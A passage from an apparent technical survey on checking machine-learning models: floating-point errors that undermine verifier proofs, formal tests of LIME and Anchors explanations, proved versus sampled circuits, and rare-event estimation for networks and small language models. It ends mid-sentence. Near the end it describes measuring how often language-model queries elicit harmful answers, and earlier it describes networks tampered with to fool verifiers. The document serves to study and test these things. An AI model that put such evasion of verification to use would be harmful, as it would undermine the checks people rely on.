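Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of images. One copy used a slope of 0 and the other a slope of 1. The copies stayed identical until the 65th update, when the input to a hidden unit was exactly 0, and they diverged from there. The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with hidden layers of 256 units, and compared the gradients (the lists of slopes that training uses) under the two choices:

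| Precision | Sets of weights with any difference | Batches of images with a difference | Median size of the difference, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 times |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 times |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | None |

Even at 16 bits, kinks rarely affect a given batch, but when they do, the change can be far larger than the gradient. At 64 bits, none of the 1,000 sampled weights were affected, but the true share could still be up to 0.3%.

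The choice of slope can also affect the trained network. In one network trained on small colour photographs with 32-bit arithmetic, test accuracy fell when the assigned slope was more than about 0.1 from zero. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside a network, removed this effect. The usual slope of 0 worked best, so most people who train networks have no reason to change it.

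A kink and ordinary rounding can both make computed slopes differ, so it helps to separate their effects. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) does this for max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several values, by counting only differences above a threshold. The right threshold varies with the network, the data and the starting weights. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that networks with rounded arithmetic can combine arbitrary outputs with arbitrary computed slopes. An explanation based on slopes therefore needs further evidence that the slopes match how the output changes.

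### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

A formal proof covers even sets of measure zero, but usually for an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, and *TAO* (2025) reports that preventing this takes considerable engineering effort and slows the system.

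Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate proofs. They took images for which a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the label, then looked for small changes that did alter it when the network ran on ordinary software. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts across two sets of images and five ways of running the same network. The success rate was higher on small colour photographs (66 of 160) than on handwritten digits (16 of 160).

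An obvious remedy is to prove the claim for a radius of 0.1 and promise it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the rounding errors fit into the gap. They discuss several alternatives:

- An exact solver would remove the verifier's own errors, but would probably be slow, and its proofs would apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic.
- A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, with extra room for the network's errors. The proof then depends on how the software carries out each operation.
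- A quantised network restricts its values to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors completely.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that careful rounding inside the verifier gives correct bounds only for the idealised network, which may differ from the deployed one. They tested eight verifiers on networks altered to behave differently depending on the number format or the order of additions. One network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier missed the altered behaviour in at least two networks.

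Szász and colleagues also prove that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses the network's precision, rounding and order of additions. If the order is unknown or varies, interval propagation can miss possible outputs. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions, such as hardware that always adds in the same order. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes attempts to verify networks as computer programs, usually in C, because the standard files for exchanging networks leave out too many details of the calculation.

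Rounding can also undermine absolute continuity. Randomised smoothing labels an image by adding random noise many times and taking the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies get that label, with p above one half, the label provably stays the same for every image within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is 1.16. (The analyst has to estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee also has a confidence level.) The proof relies on the overlap between the noise around one image and the noise around a nearby one. In exact arithmetic, each of these distributions is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

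Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that after rounding, the possible noisy copies of two similar images can be almost entirely different. A classifier's behavior on one image's copies is then little evidence of its behavior on the other's. In one example they constructed, the method guaranteed that the prediction would not change within a distance of 1.26, although a counterexample existed at 0.8. Their corrected procedure takes essentially no extra time for inputs with a limited set of values, such as 8-bit images. On the ordinary image classifiers they tested, it gave very similar results to the flawed one.

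Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides the best evidence so far on how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The standard check guarantees a prediction within radius ε if the winning class's lead over each rival exceeds L · ε, where L limits how fast the lead can change. In three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, found none. When Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, false guarantees appeared at the usual radii for ordinary test images. Rounding therefore seems to be a serious risk for networks from untrusted sources but a minor one otherwise.

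Murray's remedy is to require a lead of more than L · ε + E, where E is a proven limit on the effect of rounding anywhere within the radius. This certifies fewer inputs. For 32-bit networks, the percentages of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified are:

| Images | Ignoring rounding | With a worst-case E | With E tightened by measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
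| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The measurements come from running the network at 64 bits before deployment. Each image takes at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation per network. The correction does not reduce the number of images certified at 64 bits, but at 16 bits the method certifies none. The program that Murray tested handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory does not yet cover the specialised routines of particular hardware.

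Most verification tools still lack this correction. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV, all leading entrants in VNN-COMP 2026, among those that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. The organisers account for rounding when they check a counterexample, but a tool's report that a property holds may be true only of an idealised network without rounding.

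## How often do explanations built from samples fail when every input is checked?

A solver can check an explanation built from samples, as long as the model is small enough for proofs. The evidence therefore comes from boosted trees, small networks trained on tabular data, and small image classifiers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, were the first to check LIME and Anchors this way.

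### A pit viper and a toad

Their introductory example is a boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. It asks one yes/no question per class, and the class with the highest score wins:

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Has a tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | Has feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
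| Bug | Has six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Has fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Has a backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Gives milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Is venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

For the pit viper, Anchors produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore a reptile". A toad meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The toad is an actual entry in the dataset, not an impossible combination of features. The model never uses two of the four features in the rule, hair and teeth.

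The solver's explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These are enough because they give each of the six rival classes its lower score in the table, at most −0.0537, while "reptile" scores at least −0.0445 whether or not the animal is venomous.

### Five datasets about people

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five public datasets. The models predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 (adult), whether a loan will turn out badly (lending), whether someone will reoffend (recidivism and compas) and whether someone is a good credit risk (german). For every distinct record, the researchers took the explanation from LIME or Anchors and used a solver to look for an input that meets the explanation's conditions but gets a different prediction.

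They call an explanation optimistic if such a counterexample exists, and pessimistic if none exists but the explanation includes unnecessary conditions. The remaining explanations are correct and minimal.

| Dataset | Records | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 61.3% | 7.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% |
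| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 94.1% | 4.6% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 71.9% | 20.6% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 85.3% | 14.6% |

The LIME figures need careful reading because LIME gives features weights and does not state a rule. Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to return as many features as the solver's minimal explanation contained, then treated the list as a rule. LIME does not guarantee that its top features fix the prediction, so a counterexample does not contradict it. But for each record the solver's list had no exceptions, and on four of the five datasets LIME usually returned a different list of the same length that had some. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's linear model systematically fails to reproduce the prediction even at the input it explains.

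Anchors has a different problem, which is that its rules are short. When the solver repaired a rule, it first tried to drop the features outside the rule, so that as many of the original conditions as possible survived. The repaired explanations were still longer on average:

| Dataset | Features available | Anchors' rule | Proved, minimal | Proved, smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
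| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On the german dataset, the smallest explanation without exceptions has 6.3 conditions on average, so rules with about two conditions were almost certain to have exceptions. The lending model seems to rely on only one or two features for most loans, which would explain why Anchors did so well there.

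Checking a rule took from 0.05 seconds on average for the lending dataset to 1.33 seconds for the german dataset. For german, repairing a rule took 8 seconds on average, and finding the smallest explanation took 63 seconds.

### What one counterexample refutes

Anchors rules are only meant to have a precision of at least 95% under the method's perturbation distribution, so one counterexample does not refute them. A two-condition rule for the german dataset leaves 19 features free. Even if each had only two possible values, more than 500,000 inputs would match the rule, and a single exception among them would make it optimistic. The 99.7% figure therefore gives almost no information about how common the exceptions are.

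In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) labels every optimistic rule from Anchors "incorrect", citing the informal definition by Ribeiro and colleagues, which says that changes to the other features "do not matter". That wording does suggest that a rule should hold for every input, but the formal definition of an anchor is statistical and less strict, so the experiment doesn't show that Anchors failed to meet it.

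### Counting the exceptions

Testing the statistical promise requires measuring how many of the matching inputs break each rule. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Both the network and the rule can be written as logical formulas. A program called a model counter then estimates how many inputs match the rule, and how many of those the network assigns to the predicted class. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's precision when all matching inputs are equally likely.

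They checked Anchors' rules for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. Subtracting the average gaps that Narodytska and colleagues found gives these approximate values:

| Dataset | Reported by Anchors | All matching inputs | Matching inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

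"Near" means that an input differs from the original in at most half of the features that the rule leaves free. On the adult dataset, about a third of all inputs that match the average rule are exceptions to it, as are about a fifth of the near ones.

Confidence in the precision figures depends more on the counter's accuracy in earlier studies than on its guarantee. At the settings used, the guarantee is only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with a probability of at least 80%, which is too loose to distinguish a precision of 0.65 from one of 0.99. In earlier studies, the counter's errors were typically about 4%, which is small enough to distinguish them.

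Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the gap either. If a rule's precision were 0.65 under the distribution that Anchors samples from, 59 draws would all pass only about once in 100 billion attempts. The two precisions probably differ because they refer to different distributions, so both can be correct. Anchors fills in the free features from real records, whereas the counter gives every combination equal weight, including a husband who is female and has never married. Narodytska and colleagues note that ordinary sampling would have worked very efficiently for the count over all matching inputs. They needed the counter for cases with extra constraints, such as the restriction to nearby inputs.

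Neither distribution necessarily matches the applicants the model will be used on. The one Anchors uses is closer if future applicants resemble past ones. If they don't, the uniform count, which counts every input equally, is a better warning of what could happen.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) still tested explanations against every input except those that contradict background knowledge. Their program searches the training data for if-then rules that hold without exception, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". The solver accepts a counterexample only if it obeys all these rules.

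They tested 62 versions of 24 public datasets with three kinds of model: decision lists (if-then rules applied in order), boosted trees and binarized networks. The average percentage of explanations without a counterexample changed as follows when they added the background rules:

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
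| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Excluding inputs can only raise these percentages, because it can remove counterexamples but not add them. The increase is large, and most of Anchors' failures depended on combinations of features that never occur in the training data. But between 26% and 30% of its explanations still had a counterexample.

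In the LIME and SHAP figures, an explanation includes every feature whose weight favoured the prediction, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier LIME results. Most of the explanations that passed, from all three methods, were also longer than necessary.

Background rules also shorten proved explanations. On the adult dataset, they reduced the average size of the smallest explanation for a binarized network from 7.5 features to 3.0. On recidivism, they reduced the average for a decision list from 9.5 to 5.6. For boosted trees on lending, where the explanations were already short, the average fell only from 2.0 to 1.8.

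Contrastive explanations, which list a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction, became longer when background rules were applied. For boosted trees on the adult dataset, the smallest grew from 1.1 features to 2.1. Without the rules, an explanation might list only marital status, implying that a man would get a different prediction if he were married but his relationship were still "not in family". The rules require the explanation to include both features.

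Proof is also fast on models like these. For boosted trees, an abductive explanation took 0.08 seconds on average, while Anchors took 0.35 seconds. For binarized networks, the averages were 0.2 and 11 seconds. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to prefer sampling for small models of tabular data.

### Can the background rules be trusted?

Some of the extracted rules are true by definition, but others hold only by chance in the data. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a table of six people, in which the only man listed as "not in family" is separated. They use the rule "if male and not in family, then separated" to drop status from an explanation for a low predicted income, leaving only relationship and sex. A married man who lives apart from his wife would break the rule. The shorter explanation would also fail for him, because their example model predicts a high income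 for everyone who is married.

With real datasets, the rules held for about 99% of held-out records on average, but the program extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules failed on 0.9% of new records, a new record would break 18 rules on average. The share of records that break at least one rule could be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%, depending on whether the failures are concentrated in a few unusual records or spread over many. The shorter explanations have no guarantee for records that break a rule.

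Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rules extracted from known data may fail on unseen inputs, and suggest discarding rules that do badly on validation data. They also provide an algorithm that finds the rules an explanation depends on. This seems the more useful safeguard, since a person can easily accept "husbands are married" and reject "men outside a family are separated".

Marques-Silva concedes that the original test assumed all inputs were possible, and that the results are less negative when background knowledge is added. He still thinks such explanations are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, and cites the model-counting study in support. However, he, Ignatiev and Narodytska co-authored all three studies, so the studies don't independently confirm one another.

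### The same test on image classifiers

A different group ran a similar check on neural networks in 2025. Bassan and colleagues took 100 images from each of three datasets and tested whether the pixels chosen by Anchors, or by a similar method called SIS, were sufficient when the other pixels could vary within a small radius:

| Dataset | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | Time for Anchors | Time for SIS | Time for a proved explanation |
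|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 22% | 0.6 s | 323 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 1.2 s | 554 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 6% | 0.1 s | 95 s | 10,235 s |

These counterexamples are harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because each is a slightly altered real image. But the test again checks whether an explanation holds without exception. Alterations that change a label can be extremely rare among random ones, and Anchors tests its image rules by pasting in other pictures, not by making small changes. SIS was also slow on MNIST, taking more than twice as long as the proof.

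Proofs also take less computation when the model is easier to analyse. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so a verifier can calculate separately how much each feature could reduce the winning margin. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and four features could reduce it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three could together reduce it by at most 0.9, which is less than the margin, so the smallest explanation contains only the fourth.

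Additive models cannot represent interactions between features, which often makes them less accurate. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that allowing interactions makes finding the smallest explanation as hard as it is for unrestricted networks, even if each interaction involves only a fixed number of features. They avoid this difficulty either by limiting how much the interactions overlap or by requiring a stronger guarantee, in which a feature that appears in several interactions may take a different value in each.

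A correct explanation can fail to meet the stronger guarantee. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two interactions share a free feature. They contribute −2 and 3 if the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the prediction is safe. But the stronger guarantee must also hold in the impossible case where the feature is 0 in one interaction and 1 in the other, and the total could then fall to −4. They nevertheless report that, on nine benchmarks, their explanations were significantly smaller than those from the deletion algorithm, and that their models were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

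### Circuits found from three images

Hadad and colleagues made the same comparison for explanations of a network's inner workings. They used two versions of the deletion algorithm to look for circuits in four small vision networks. Both versions start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time by setting it to zero. The sampled version accepts a removal if the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output on three images. For classifiers, it compares only the score of the correct class. The proved version accepts a removal only if a verifier, α,β-CROWN, proves that the tolerance holds for every image within a small radius of any of those three.

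Most verifiers analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues use a paired ("siamese") encoding. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and treat the pair as a single network. The verifier can then bound the difference between the two outputs.

The small network shows why the shared input matters. Suppose the circuit keeps only the second unit, ReLU(x2 − x1), and each input can move by 0.1 from (0.4, 0.5). Analysed separately, the full network and the circuit each have outputs between 0 and 0.3, so they could differ by up to 0.3. With a shared input, the second unit cancels and the difference is ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.05, a test at (0.4, 0.5) alone would accept this circuit, because both outputs are 0.1. But a verifier would reject it, because at (0.5, 0.4) the full network outputs 0.1 and the circuit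 outputs 0.

Hadad and colleagues built about 100 circuits of each kind per network, then checked the sampled ones with the verifier:

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Proved circuit | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
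| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

TaxiNet guides a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the runway. Rounding aside, all the proved circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm accepts a removal only with a proof. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits for which the verifier ran out of time.

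The sampled circuits failed mostly because they were missing a few components. On MNIST, the sampled circuit lacked on average about four of the proved circuit's neurons and had fewer than one extra.

Three images are a very weak test, though, and the sampled version included no altered images. On CIFAR-10 the proved search took about 13,000 times as long. In that time, the sampled version could have tested thousands of random alterations or searched deliberately for bad ones, which might have caught many of the failures. The experiment shows that agreement on three images often does not extend to altered versions of them, but it does not show that more thorough sampling would do as badly.

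### How much the settings matter

On MNIST, the share of robust circuits fell from 46% at a radius of 0.005 to 19% at 0.01 and 0% at 0.05. The proved circuit grew with the radius, averaging 29 of the 34 neurons at 0.05. On TaxiNet, the proved circuit needed nearly all eight filters at a radius of 0.01. The two kinds of circuit are therefore similar in size only at small radii, because at larger radii the proved circuit contains most of the network.

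The result depends just as much on what the circuit has to preserve. The main MNIST test requires the correct class's score to stay within 2 of its value in the full network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the predicted class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. These circuits averaged 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the proved ones. Sampling looks much better on this test to someone who only wants to know which components produce the label.

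Researchers commonly set the components outside a circuit to zero or to their average values. Hadad and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still works when those components take any values that the full network could produce for images within a given radius. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test. On CIFAR-10, however, the verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks.

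Proved circuits are not always minimal either. One pass of the deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation when the explanation is made of input features, but it can fail for circuits because two components of a network can cancel each other out. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the algorithm keeps both, even though removing both would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must tolerate simultaneous changes to the input and to the components outside the circuit. The proof assumes that the outside components have at least as much freedom to vary as the input and that any mixture of their possible values is allowed.

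Small vision networks can be checked exactly, so researchers can measure how often a sampling method gets the answer wrong and which components it misses. We cannot infer the failure rate for circuits in a large language model from them. The rate on MNIST alone ranges from 27% to 100% depending on the radius and the measure of agreement, and the largest of the four networks has only 72 components. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, and suggest probabilistic and statistical guarantees for future work.

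## How can behaviour too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

Most learned systems in use are far too large to check exactly, and if n draws produce no failures, we can conclude only that the failure probability is probably below about 3/n. Systems with failure probabilities of 10^-10 and 10^-20 will both almost certainly pass a million draws, but over a billion uses the first has about a 10% chance of failing at least once, while the second has practically none. The difference matters even more if the inputs change after testing, because a failure can then become up to r times as likely, where r is the bound on the density ratio.

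For such small numbers, the useful measure of accuracy is relative error, which is the error divided by the true probability p. In a sample of N independent draws, the share of failures typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is small, dividing by p gives

relative error ≈ 1/√(Np)

If a behaviour has probability p, estimating p from 1/p draws leaves a relative error of about 100%, and reducing the error to 10% takes 100/p draws. For claim B, that the small network's output is at least 0.0001, the two numbers are about 5,000 and 500,000 draws.

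An estimate of a very small probability p can have a small absolute error and still be poor. If p is 10^-9, always answering zero gives an absolute error of only one billionth, but a relative error of 100%. With fewer than about 1/p draws, this answer even has a smaller mean squared error than sampling (p², compared with roughly p/N for N draws). A method for estimating rare events is therefore only worth using if it is more accurate than always answering zero.

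### Drawing from the suspect regions

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x):

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · 1[x fails] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[x fails]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and 1[x fails] is 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. The last expression is an average over draws from q in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For continuous inputs, p and q are densities and integrals replace the sums.

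Claim B fails on a band around the diagonal of area about 0.0002. Suppose an analyst suspects that failures lie near the diagonal and draws uniformly from a wider band, where the inputs differ by less than 0.001. The wider band has an area of about 0.002, so each failure has a weight of 0.002. About one draw in ten fails, and 1,000 draws give an estimate of about 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, with a relative error of just under 10%. Plain sampling would need more than half a million draws to reach the same relative error.

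A bad choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. If the analyst drew only from the half of the wider band where x1 is below 0.5, the estimate would settle at 0.0001, half the true value. The analyst could not detect this error from the sample, because no draw could land on the other failures. A q that covers all the failures but makes some of them very unlikely is almost as bad. Most samples then miss those failures, and the occasional sample that includes one gives far too high an estimate because that failure has a very large weight.

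The weights are density ratios, so they too can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

For this reason, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting instead. This technique goes back to research on particle transmission published in 1951. It writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities:

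P(failure) = P1 · P2 · … · PK

Each factor is the probability that an input passes the next threshold on the way to failure, given that it has passed the one before. Setting the thresholds requires a measure of how close each input is to failing. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so that the label changes when the difference reaches zero.

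The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues use chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the next threshold so that the top tenth pass it. If at least a tenth already fail, use failure itself as the threshold.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share that passed.
4. Discard the rest, and copy survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
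5. Move each copy by many small random steps, so that the copies spread out over the region beyond the threshold. With a uniform input distribution, this just means rejecting any step that leaves the region.
6. Return to step 2, unless the last threshold was failure itself.

For claim B, an input is closer to failing when the output is lower. With perfect sampling, the stages would be:

| Stage | Output below | Share of the previous region | Probability so far |
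|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0513 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.0002 |

No stage involves an event rarer than one in ten, so a moderate number of inputs is enough for each.

Claim A, that the output is positive, fails with probability zero under uniform draws, so in exact arithmetic its thresholds would keep shrinking towards 0 forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen limit, and report zero. In one experiment the limit was e^-250, or about 10^-109. They acknowledge that the method can miss counterexamples if they lie on a set of measure zero.

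One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the network's 500 properties were false. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no counterexample for eight of the 172, while splitting found at least one for each. Both methods correctly reported no counterexamples for the 328 true properties. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

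The evidence that the estimates are accurate covers only the more common failures. Webb and colleagues compared the estimates with those from plain sampling where plain sampling was reliable, which on this benchmark meant probabilities above about 3 × 10^-7, and the two agreed closely. For the rarest failures, exact verification confirms that counterexamples exist but does not measure how likely they are. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and again agreed with plain sampling.

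Webb and colleagues also used the method to track a digit classifier during training meant to make it resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. The estimated probability that a random change of up to 0.2 would alter the label fell during training. For changes of up to 0.3, the probability began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The proof-based method they used for comparison ran out of memory at both sizes.

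Splitting relies on the score to guide samples towards failures. Suppose a system outputs |x1 − x2| + 0.5 everywhere except on a tiny square near (0.9, 0.1), where it outputs 0, and Claim B fails only on that square. If none of the first draws landed in the square, the surviving points would gather around the diagonal x1 = x2, where the output is closest to failing outside the square, and the method would probably estimate the failure probability as zero.

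### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied how often a random text would make a transformer choose a particular next token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of text, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal digits. In each distribution, the token at each position was drawn independently of the others.

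To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts per distribution. They then selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The measurements for the rarest tokens are rough, since a token with a probability of 10^-9 turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

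Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One keeps the positions independent but favours words that tend to raise the target token's score:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T)

Here s_i(x_i) estimates how much the token x_i at position i raises the target's score, on average over the rest of the text. The temperature T controls how strongly q favours such tokens. This method cannot represent effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. The other method weights each whole text by exp(score/T) and explores texts by a random walk that changes one token at a time.

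The remaining two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random texts, fit a distribution to its internal values or scores, and use that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare behaviour. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, starts from the list of 512 numbers that the model computes just before the final scores. It splits the list from each run into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. From 65,536 runs this gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and the estimate is the share of them for which the target token gets the highest score. Sorting makes this share quick to compute without going through all the pairs. The estimate is valid only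 if the two parts vary independently.

Wu and Hilton score an estimate g of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/g − ln(p/g) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance more heavily. It depends only on the ratio of p to g, which makes it a measure of relative error. The averages over the eight distributions were:

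| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version took the lead in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But even its loss of 1.48 equals that of estimates that are always 11 times too high or always 3.8 times too low. Results also varied widely between distributions. In the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 0.55 on texts with a simple repeating pattern and 2.30 on a type of Python name, where the best constant estimate had a loss of 2.49.

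The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. Someone estimating the probability of a truly rare behaviour would not have those true probabilities.

Despite the ranking, Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling and multilevel splitting both have to find an input that produces the rare output. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2^-256. Extrapolation's weakness is that it has to assume randomness or independence. When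 Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more runs, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute this to dependence between parts that the method treats as independent.

The experiment covers only single tokens, which a developer could filter out, and texts whose positions are independent, unlike those in real text. The behaviours that worry people usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

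### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study longer outputs from commercial models. Their method uses the randomness in how a language model usually picks its words, which means the same query can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. The probability that a query produces the behaviour is its elicitation probability. A query that fails to elicit the behaviour in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which a pass/fail result would not show.

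Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 0.00001, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries. Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best of n queries will be from a much smaller test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

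ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

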